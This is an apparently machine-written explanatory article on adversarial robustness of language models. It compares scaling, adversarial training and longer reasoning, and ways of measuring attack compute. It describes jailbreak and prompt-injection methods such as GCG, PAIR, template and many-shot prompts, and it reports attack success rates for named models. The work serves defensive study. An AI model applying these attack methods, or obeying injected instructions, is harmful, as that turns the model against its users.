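# Robustness per unit of compute: model scale, adversarial training and inference-time reasoning

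## What are the three ways to make a language model harder to attack?

A language model's robustness is how well it keeps to its intended behaviour when someone designs inputs to break it. Language models run chatbots, coding assistants and agents that browse the web or send email. People attack them to obtain forbidden instructions, extract private data or turn an agent against its user. A developer can use computing power (compute) to make these attacks harder in three ways: training a larger model, training the model on examples of attacks, or letting the model reason for longer before it answers. These methods use compute at different times, and only training on attacks requires the developer to guess beforehand what attackers will try.

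### Tokens, training and inference

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The numbers inside the model that determine these probabilities are its parameters, most of which are called weights. A large model has billions of parameters.

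Training sets a model's parameters in two stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then refines the model with examples of good answers and rewards for desirable outputs. Most of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from post-training.

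A developer uses training compute once, to build the model, and inference compute each time the finished model answers. The common unit for both is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as a single addition or multiplication.

A reasoning model works in two stages, as Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* It first writes reasoning tokens, each of which depends on the input and the reasoning so far, and then writes an answer based on the input and the reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares a reasoning model with an ordinary one on a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it drowns. The ordinary model answered "a sugar cube" and then made up a justification for each line. The reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared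 them with the clues and chose the coffee bean, writing nearly twice as much text in the process.

Developers can control the length of this reasoning with reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model should think, or with a reasoning budget, a fixed cap on reasoning tokens. Researchers who want exact control use budget forcing. When the model reaches the cap, the software inserts a marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the words "Final Answer:". If the model is about to stop early, the software adds "Wait," and the model continues. Wu and colleagues used this method to vary the budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens for the same model and question.

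### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives a fairly harmless example. The model refused to explain how to plagiarise academic work without getting caught, but when asked how people had managed this in previous years, it described copying and paraphrasing without citation. In the terms of the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the first question is the seed prompt and the disguised version is the attack prompt. A jailbreak test measures how much worse the model behaves on the attack prompt than on the seed prompt. The answers can be hard to grade. An automatic grader scored this one as a violation, but Zaremba and colleagues found nothing illegal in it and concluded that the rule was ambiguous.

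In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party and the user is often the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from the user's task. The attack works because language models take in data and instructions through the same channel, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

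Zaremba and colleagues built a simple test of robustness. The prompt starts with an instruction to ignore all text between two tags, and a sum such as 74 + 98 follows the tags. The attacker controls only the text between the tags and uses it to claim that the user has specifically requested the answer 42. A robust model answers 172, and the attack succeeds if the model answers 42. The instruction to ignore the tagged text is a security specification, which is a rule, stated in the prompt or learned in training, for how the model should treat hostile input. Nobody needs to judge whether the model misbehaved, because the sum has only one right answer and the rule is unambiguous.

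### Measuring an attack

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) counts only the cases that the model handled correctly before the attack. Otherwise, a weak model's ordinary mistakes, such as arithmetic errors, would count as successful attacks.

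An ASR means little without the number of attempts behind it. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% for attackers who get ten attempts. Suppose that every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success. The chance of at least one success in ten would then be $1-(1-p)^{10}$, and setting this to one half gives a $p$ of about 6.7%. One developer could report 7% and another 50% for the same system, and both would be right. (Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures, so the conversion is only a rough one.)

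Results also depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and its gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the model's error. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, which are all that users of a commercial chatbot can see. But Vassilev and colleagues note that attack strings found on models with downloadable weights can also work on closed models.

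An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence in use, whereas a static attack stays the same whatever the defence. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, and they want every new defence to be tested against strong adaptive attacks. A low ASR against a fixed list of old jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

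Most of the experiments that compare the three methods use one or more of these attacks:

- Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is a white-box attack that adds a short string of tokens, often gibberish, to the end of a prompt. In each round it uses gradients to find promising single-token swaps, tries them and keeps the best.
- Template prompts are ready-made wrappers for any forbidden request, such as a role-play script or an instruction never to refuse. They are static attacks, and many of them circulate on social media.
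- A second language model can rewrite the prompt, read the target's reply and use the failure to plan its next attempt. A program called PAIR works like this, as does one by Zaremba and colleagues that gives up after 25 attempts, and neither needs the target's weights.
- Many-shot prompts fill the input with a long run of invented examples in which a model does what the attacker wants. They exploit the tendency of language models to continue a pattern, and the attacker can strengthen them by adding more examples.
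- Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the pixels of an image in small steps, each in a direction that increases the model's error. After each step it pulls the total change back within a fixed limit, so that a person still sees the same picture.

### When the developer pays for each method

Scaling means training a model with more parameters. A larger model uses more compute during training and again for every token it reads or writes, because each token requires more arithmetic. Developers mostly scale models to make them more capable, so any added robustness is a by-product. They don't need to know anything about the attacks to get it.

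Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs paired with the correct behaviour. Howe and colleagues do this in rounds. In each round, they run attacks against the current model on a random sample of the training examples and add 200 new attacked examples to a pool. They then train the model on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and the clean data, and repeat the process with the updated model. The clean examples are included to preserve the model's ordinary performance. The developer spends the extra compute once, on both the search for attacks and the training. The finished model has as many parameters as before, so answering takes no more compute.

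The mathematical form of the idea comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta} \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct answer. These pairs of inputs and answers come from the distribution $D$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the input, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that shift no pixel by more than a small amount. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that gives the highest loss for each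 input. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to make the average of this worst-case loss, $\rho(\theta)$, as low as possible. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training.

This objective is attractive because it guarantees that no attack within $S$ can succeed if the loss stays small for every change in $S$. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. Against the strongest attacks they tested, their best networks still recognised more than 89% of handwritten digits, but only 46% of images in a harder set of small colour photographs.

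The formula has to change for text, since one cannot add a small number to a word. Zaremba and colleagues replace $x+\delta$ with $t(x)$, where $t$ is any transformation from a set $T$ that leaves the correct answer unchanged. In the test with the tags, $x$ is the prompt with its sum, $y$ is 172, and $t$ inserts the attacker's text between the tags. The guarantee is weaker for text because no one can list all the ways of rephrasing a request, whereas a limit on pixel changes is easy to write down. The developer also has to train against some set $T$ before knowing which attacks the model will face. Zaremba and colleagues compare the outcome to a game of whack-a-mole, in which developers train against known attacks and attackers find new ones. Adversarial training is therefore a one-time use of compute only until attackers find a new attack. Even so, according to the second key update of the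 *International AI Safety Report* (2025), such training continued to improve during 2025 and success rates for prompt injection declined over time.

Longer reasoning shifts the extra compute to inference, where the developer uses it on every query. (Models also need extra training to reason well, but developers already do this to improve mathematics and coding.) A transcript published by Zaremba and colleagues suggests how the extra tokens can help. In a many-shot version of the test with the tags, the model noted that the repeated demands for 42 were all inside the block it had to ignore, then multiplied 66 by 53. Reasoning let it apply the security specification to an attack it had not seen in training. That is the main appeal of the method, and OpenAI's o1 models became more robust on many tasks as they reasoned longer, without any adversarial training for those tasks. The developer can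 also change the amount of reasoning after release, but not the model's size.

Inference-time reasoning can take a lot of compute. A model that writes 16,000 reasoning tokens before a 400-token answer produces 41 times as many tokens as one that gives the same answer directly. Unless the developer can tell risky requests from the rest, the model will also do this extra reasoning for honest users.

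### Two budgets

Compute that a developer puts into a larger model is not available for adversarial training or for longer reasoning at inference time. The best division depends partly on how many queries the model will answer. Training compute is used once, so the amount per query falls as use grows, while the total compute for reasoning rises with each query. Opposite choices could therefore be best for a model that serves a small research group and one that serves a billion people, even if both face the same attacks.

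Attackers can also use more compute, by running GCG for more rounds, giving a rewriting model more attempts or writing longer many-shot prompts. Howe and colleagues found that success rates rise smoothly as attackers use more compute, even against adversarially trained models. A defence that holds against an attack with little compute may therefore fail against the same attack with a hundred times as much, so an ASR at one fixed attack strength cannot show which method gives more robustness per unit of compute. A fair comparison measures how much more compute an attacker needs for each unit the developer adds to defence. The developer also has to protect every query, whereas an attacker uses compute only on the attacks and may need just one of them to work.

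## How can defence and attack be measured on one compute scale?

Developers run language models to train them and answer queries, and attackers run them to search for inputs that make the target model fail. One can therefore estimate both sides' compute in FLOPs from each model's size and the number of tokens it processes. Deciding which computation to count as part of an attack, and when the attack counts as a success, takes more judgement.

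### Counting FLOPs

When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with $N$ parameters therefore uses about $2N$ FLOPs per token in this forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes about $4N$ FLOPs per token. Training on $D$ tokens and later processing $T$ tokens therefore take about

$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND, \qquad C_{\text{inference}} \approx 2NT.$$

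The European Commission's guidelines for AI developers include an example that fits the first formula, $6ND$. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens used $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs.

The tokens in $T$ include those the model reads as well as those it writes. For a prompt of $P$ tokens, $R$ tokens of reasoning and an answer of $A$ tokens, a query takes about $2N(P+R+A)$ FLOPs. Doubling the model's size therefore raises the cost of a query about as much as doubling the tokens it processes. More generally, a model $k$ times as large that answers directly costs as much per query as the original model with

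$$R = (k-1)(P+A)$$

reasoning tokens. With a 600-token prompt and a 400-token answer, doubling the model's size costs as much as 1,000 tokens of reasoning. A model that reasons for 16,000 tokens costs as much per query as one 17 times its size that answers at once.

This equivalence counts only the compute used to answer a query. Doubling $N$ also doubles the training compute, or quadruples it if the developer doubles the training tokens too. Total inference compute equals training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. The same formulas therefore give a break-even volume, the number of queries at which the one-time training compute equals the added reasoning compute it replaces.

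The formulas are approximations that leave out most of the computation in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text, so very long reasoning takes somewhat more compute than $2NT$. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these $N$ should count only the parameters used.

Howe and colleagues define the compute used in adversarial training as $C_{\text{adv}} = C_{\text{train}} + C_{\text{search}}$, where $C_{\text{search}}$ is the compute used to search for attacks. They estimate both terms by recording the forward and backward passes in each round.

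### Why a fixed number of attempts misleads

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical models that an attacker asks for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies on the first attempt, the other only on the tenth. After ten attempts, both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, even though the second took ten times as much effort to break.

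By contrast, testing with a single attempt hides how quickly risk grows over repeated attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) notes that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 independent attempts, using the formula $1-(1-p)^k$ for $k$ attempts that each succeed with probability $p$. The paper also reports a test in which 50 harmful requests were sent to Llama 2-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, 100 times each and without any jailbreak. The strictest automatic grader found no successes with one answer per request, but with 100 answers, half of the requests succeeded at least once. An informal check by hand put the figure at 42%, so grading errors probably don't explain most of the increase.

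Even when attempts are independent, the formula gives the wrong ASR if $p$ is an average over a set of requests. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time on half the requests and never on the other half. The average is 10%, so the formula predicts an ASR of 65% after ten attempts. The true figure is 45%, and no number of attempts can bring it above 50%.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of this in jailbreak data from several commercial models. On each prompt, the chance that every attempt fails fell exponentially with the number of attempts, $k$, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all prompts, this chance fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of $k$, because a few very resistant prompts accounted for most of the remaining failures. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt jailbroke it within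 the attempts allowed.

A tester can use this pattern to predict the effect of many attempts from a few. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, they derive

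$$\text{ASR}@N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}@n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts tested, $N$ (here not the parameter count) is the larger number of interest, and $\alpha$ is smaller when more of the requests are very resistant. With an $\alpha$ of 0.4, an attack that succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 attempts would succeed on about 84% within 1,000. If all requests were equally hard, the same measurement would imply almost 100%. The method's predictions for 1,000 attempts, made from 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

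The number of attempts can decide which attack looks stronger, because success rates grow at different speeds. Feng and colleagues found that an attack that makes small random changes to a request did worse than another attack, ADV-LLM, when each had one attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt.

Nguyen and colleagues saw a larger reversal on the small model Vicuna. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 replies, while a science-fiction template scored 32% with one. When each was allowed five replies, the rewriting attack scored 16% and the template 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. Even with the same number of replies, the rewriting attack used extra compute because it also called the model to rewrite prompts and check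 for refusals.

### Charging each attack for its compute

Ehghaghi and colleagues replace the number of attempts with the FLOPs behind them. In each step of their procedure, an attack proposes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge model decides whether the reply is unsafe. The attack stops at its first success or after ten steps. They compare template prompts, PAIR and GCG, whose costs per step are

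$$
\begin{aligned}
c_{\text{template}} &= 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J,\\
c_{\text{PAIR}} &= c_{\text{template}} + 2N_A L_A,\\
c_{\text{GCG}} &= c_{\text{template}} + (128+3)\cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

$N_M$, $N_J$ and $N_A$ are the parameter counts of the target, the judge and the model that rewrites prompts for PAIR. $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the length of the target's reply, $L_J$ and $L_A$ are the numbers of tokens that the judge and the rewriting model process, and $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the combined length of the prompt and the string GCG adds. Each GCG step runs a forward pass on each of 128 candidate strings, and the 3 accounts for the gradient.

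These differences are large. For a target with 7 billion parameters, a 250-token reply takes 3.5 TFLOP (trillion FLOPs). One GCG step on a 100-token prompt takes another 183 TFLOP, so it uses more than 50 times as much of the target's compute as one template. Both count as one attempt when ASR is measured at ten attempts.

From these costs, Ehghaghi and colleagues draw a risk-compute curve. For each limit on the number of steps, they plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average FLOPs used per request. They summarise the curve with two numbers:

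- Compute to 50% risk is the average compute per request at the first tested limit where at least half the requests have succeeded. It is infinite if the attack never gets that far.
- Average efficiency measures how much risk the attacker gains for the compute used. Ehghaghi and colleagues define it as the area under the curve divided by the largest average compute. That ratio is an average risk without units, but they report values in risk per TFLOP, which implies a further division by compute.

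The second measure can still compare attacks when the first is infinite. On one of the models, for instance, neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50% risk, but PAIR was seven times as efficient as GCG.

*TRACE* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the attacker's average compute budget divided by the ASR. An attack that uses 60 TFLOP per request and succeeds on 30% of requests therefore needs 200 TFLOP per success. This figure is finite whenever the attack sometimes succeeds, and dividing it by the figure for an undefended model shows how many times more compute the attacker needs per success against the defence. But it gives only one point on the curve, so it still depends on when the attacker gives up.

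### What the compute measure shows

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models on 200 harmful requests from the standard HarmBench set, repeating each test with ten random seeds. The table gives the compute to 50% risk in TFLOP for nine of the models, with the attack success rate after ten steps in brackets.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B parameters | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
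| Qwen2.5, 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Tulu 3, 8B, before post-training | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
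| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

The compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that use a lot of compute but poorly against those that use little. In support of this, ten templates still broke the 7B model on 94% of requests.

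The 20-fold and 2.8-fold figures are harder to interpret. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each GCG step on it takes far more compute. Much of the 20-fold rise therefore comes from the extra compute per step rather than from additional steps.

For templates, the judge's compute distorts the comparison in the other direction. The judge has 8 billion parameters whatever the size of the target. Even ten replies of 320 tokens would take the 0.5B model only about 3 TFLOP, so most of the 8.2 TFLOP in the table must come from the judge. An attacker who reads the replies in person doesn't need the judge, and would use about 15 times as much compute on the 7B model as on the 0.5B model for the same number of template attempts.

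The Tulu 3 results show that more training can make a model easier to attack. Tulu 3 is an open model family that includes a version from each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, made it much more robust. The ASR of templates then rose from 50% to 67% after the next stage, which trains the model to prefer the better of two answers, and to 90% after the last, which rewards it for answers that a program can check.

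GCG and PAIR attacks also succeeded more often after preference training, but the last stage made little difference to GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks and that the rewards in the last stage did little to encourage refusal, though they did not test either explanation. A developer's total training compute is therefore a poor guide to robustness unless one knows what the training rewarded.

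Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. After this training, PAIR needed 43% more compute to reach 50% risk, and templates needed 16% more. But GCG's attack success rate rose from 36% to 67%, and it reached 50% risk, which it had not done against Qwen3-4B. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to training on attacks in natural language, whereas GCG produces unnatural strings of tokens.

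The gains also varied with the type of request. Under template attacks, the compute needed to reach 50% risk differed about fivefold between harassment and cybercrime requests, and cybercrime requests gave the attacker more risk per FLOP than they did on the original model.

The main patterns held on JailbreakBench, a second set of 100 requests. The rises from 0.5B to 7B were 19.8-fold for GCG and 2.7-fold for templates. This is only a partial replication because the two sets share some requests.

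The limit of ten steps is a bigger problem, especially for GCG. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps, with 512 candidates per step. "Not reached" in the table therefore means only that a very short attack failed.

The judge also counts some failed PAIR attacks as successes, because it is given the rewritten prompt and the reply but not the original goal. In one published example, the goal was to get instructions for downloading files from The Pirate Bay without getting caught. By the tenth step, PAIR had turned this into a request for help with sharing open-source software, and the judge marked the harmless answer as unsafe. If this happened often, PAIR used more compute per real success than the table suggests.

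### Attack compute as a fraction of pre-training

Howe and colleagues often divide an attack's FLOPs by the FLOPs used to pre-train the target. They do this to compare attacks with the same number of steps on models of different sizes. The cost of each step is proportional to the target's size $N$. For Pythia, a family of open models for research, so is the cost of pre-training, because every model in the family saw the same 300 billion tokens:

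$$\frac{C_{\text{attack}}}{C_{\text{pre-train}}} \approx \frac{N \times (\text{a constant}) \times \text{steps}}{6N \times 3 \times 10^{11}}.$$

$N$ cancels, so for a given attack and prompt length the fraction is proportional to the number of steps. It is therefore a reasonable way to test whether larger models withstand more steps.

But expressing attack compute as a fraction of pre-training compute leaves out the absolute amount an attacker needs. One millionth of pre-training compute is about $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs for the smallest Pythia model in the study, which has 7.6 million parameters, and $2.1 \times 10^{16}$ for the largest, which has 11.6 billion. Two models that break at the same fraction can therefore differ 1,500-fold in the compute needed to break them.

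The ratio of attack compute to pre-training compute also depends on how much text the developer used. The exact numbers for Qwen2.5 are not public, but Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion, or 60 and 35 times Pythia's total. If the same attack broke a Pythia model and a Qwen2.5 model of equal size, it would use a far smaller fraction of the Qwen2.5 model's pre-training compute. The Qwen2.5 model would look less robust only because its developer trained it on more text.

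The division does not change the usual measure of progress across rounds of adversarial training on a single model, the offense-defense slope. This slope is how fast the attacker's required compute grows as the defender's compute grows, with both on logarithmic scales. The divisor is constant for a single model, so dividing by it shifts the line without changing its slope.

### What FLOPs leave out

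Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to measure compute in FLOPs because they don't depend on the hardware or on how efficiently the software uses it. One can convert FLOPs into energy, time or money for a particular set of chips. But the researchers acknowledge that FLOPs may not reflect practical limits such as memory bandwidth, latency and how much work can run in parallel.

Limits on time and memory matter when choosing between a larger model and longer reasoning, even when both use the same number of FLOPs. A model writes its reasoning one token at a time, so at 100 tokens a second, the user waits 160 seconds for 16,000 tokens. A developer can split a larger model's arithmetic across more chips and return a direct answer much sooner. But the larger model takes up more memory for as long as it is in service, even when few people use it.

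*Fair ASR* (2026) objects that a FLOP count combines resources with different practical limits, and that outsiders usually don't know how many FLOPs a closed model uses. It proposes instead to give every attack the same number of calls to the target. This suits an attacker who fears losing an account after too many suspicious requests. However, a short refusal and a reply with 16,000 reasoning tokens each count as one call, so the number of calls doesn't show how much compute the developer used for defence.

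A count of FLOPs doesn't include human skill, and an expert who writes a jailbreak by hand may use almost no compute. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures such attacks by how long its experts take. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. The increase applies only to some models and types of request, and AISI still found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it tested.

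An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can also reuse it. If it costs $F$ to find and $c$ to use, each of $m$ uses costs $F/m + c$ on average. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates $F$ in dollars for an attacker who works through a pool of candidate prompts and drops the weak ones early. For some models and types of harm, no candidate in the pool was universal, and the estimated cost of finding one, if it exists, was at least $14,200 with 95% confidence. Spread over 10,000 requests, that lower bound comes to $1.42 per request.

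Howe and colleagues run a new GCG search for every input, and Ehghaghi and colleagues likewise count the compute for nearly all their attacks separately for each input. Both therefore overestimate the compute needed by an attacker who already has a reusable prompt, or who can develop one on a smaller model and transfer it to the target.

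## Does a larger model resist attacks better?

Attacking a larger model takes more FLOPs, because automated attacks run the target repeatedly and each run uses more compute. But the attacks don't reliably fail more often. Their success rate depends mostly on how well the developer trained the model to resist them.

### Classifiers without safety training

Howe and colleagues tested ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The Pythia models all had the same training, so they are well suited to isolating the effect of size. Qwen2.5 is far more capable, but its models went through several further stages of training, and its developer has not released the training data.

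Most of the experiments used classifiers, which choose between two labels instead of writing text. The researchers made each one by replacing the last layer of a language model and training the result on 20,000 examples of one of six tasks. The models classified emails as spam or legitimate (Spam) and film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB). They also picked the more helpful (Helpful) or more harmless (Harmless) of two chatbot conversations, checked whether a user's password matched the system's (PasswordMatch), and judged which of two words was longer (WordLength).

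Most of these tasks are simple enough for tiny models. The smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of emails correctly before any attack, and the largest at least 99%. Helpful and Harmless were much harder. No model reached 75% accuracy on either, and guessing would give about 50%.

All three attacks add a string of tokens to the end of the input. GCG adds ten tokens. BEAST builds a 25-token string one token at a time, keeping the seven best candidates at each step, and needs no gradients. A baseline tries up to 1,280 random ten-token strings. In one PasswordMatch example, the system password was "spinodal" and the user entered "distraught", followed by gibberish that the model had been instructed to ignore. The attack succeeds if the model grants access.

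How much size helped depended on the task. On IMDB, ten rounds of GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and under 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models did somewhat better on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam, and there was no clear trend on Helpful. Results for the other attacks were similarly mixed.

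Even the IMDB result is modest for the compute involved, since the largest Pythia model has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest and ten rounds is a short attack. The researchers used only two rounds on WordLength, Helpful and Harmless to keep the rates away from 0% and 100%, so readers can compare model sizes within a task but not results across tasks.

Differences in robustness between model sizes were smaller for Qwen2.5 than for Pythia, partly because the largest Qwen2.5 model tested was only 28 times the size of the smallest. Howe and colleagues suspect the training data, much of which came from larger models, also contributed, but they did not test this.

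### More compute for the attacker

The researchers described how the ASR rises with attack compute by fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

Here $\rho$ is the ASR, $\kappa$ is the compute used for the attack, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model, task and attack. The slope $a$ measures how much the attacker gains from extra compute. Ten times as much compute raises an ASR of 10% to 53% if $a$ is 1, but only to 26% if $a$ is 0.5.

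Under GCG, larger Pythia models generally had shallower slopes on Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless, so they resisted better as the attack grew stronger. On PasswordMatch and WordLength, size hardly affected the slope. But larger models had steeper slopes under BEAST on Spam and under the random baseline on WordLength.

Attacks on larger Pythia models generally needed more rounds to reach a given attack success rate. Attacks on Qwen2.5 models needed about the same number of rounds at every size, so larger models were harder to attack mainly because each round used more FLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured a 20-fold rise of this kind. In both families, the total FLOPs needed for an attack always rose with model size.

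### Models trained to refuse

In one of Howe and colleagues' tests, though, each larger model was more robust than the one before. They added GCG strings to harmful questions from the StrongREJECT dataset and gave them to the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which the developer had trained to refuse such requests. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether the model had answered.

Without an attack, the smallest model refused 56% of the questions, compared with 98% for the largest. Since the ASR counts only questions that the model refused at first, the small model's score leaves out the other 44%. The questions that remain are probably those it refuses most firmly, so the ASR may understate the benefit of size.

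Howe and colleagues attribute the trend to safety training. In their own experiments, they found that larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given robustness, and they argue that larger Qwen2.5 models likewise learned more from the same safety training. This is plausible, but the test does not separate the effect of size from that of safety training, because every model in it had been safety-trained. A fairer test would vary the amount of safety training at each model size.

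Ehghaghi and colleagues' results also suggest that training matters more than size, since the attack success rate of template prompts varied far more across the stages of Tulu 3's post-training than across sizes of Qwen2.5.

### An older result across developers

In 2024, larger models even appeared to be worse at resisting jailbreaks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined which safety tests merely track a model's general ability or training compute. They collected scores for 26 chat models and found or estimated the training compute of 21, using the formula $6ND$ where no figure was public. They calculated Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and run from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). The correlation between jailbreak resistance and compute was negative, so models pre-trained with more compute tended to be easier to jailbreak.

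The jailbreak scores came from three attacks: prompts written by people, GCG, and a method in which a language model explores a branching tree of rewritten prompts. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data and found the three sets of scores so closely correlated that it averaged them into one. Agreement between the attacks is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

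The models also came from many developers, who put different amounts of effort into safety training. A few large models with little safety training and a few small, cautious ones would be enough to make the correlation negative, even if size itself did no harm. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlation is now mainly of historical interest.

### Larger and smaller models of one generation

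Comparing models that one developer released at about the same time removes some of these differences. Anthropic's Claude tiers, from cheapest to most expensive, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Mythos. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for general use. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares three tiers on prompt injection. The first row of the table below comes from a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that the security company Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI developers. The other rows come from attackers who adapted to the test scenarios. All the figures are for models that reasoned before answering and had no extra safeguards.

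| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, ASR within 15 attempts | 5.9% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Coding, scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 7 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Computer use, scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Browser use, scenarios broken within 10 attempts | 9 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 71 of 129 |

Mythos 5, the most expensive of the three models, did not come first on any of the four tests, and Sonnet 5, the cheapest, came first on two. The gap between them was widest in browser use, where 29.7% of individual attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. An earlier model in the top tier, Mythos Preview, did much better, with a rate of 5.9% in the May card for Claude Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat. Both cards give 31.5% for Opus 4.8, so a change in the test probably doesn't explain the difference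 between the two Mythos models.

Robustness rose more consistently with capability among OpenAI's models on the Gray Swan benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT 5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three variants, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. But the developer mattered more than the tier, as Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was more robust than all three.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports similar results from a public competition run by Gray Swan. In the competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models without the user noticing. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Across developers, however, capability was at best weakly correlated with robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models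 at the time, had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5%.

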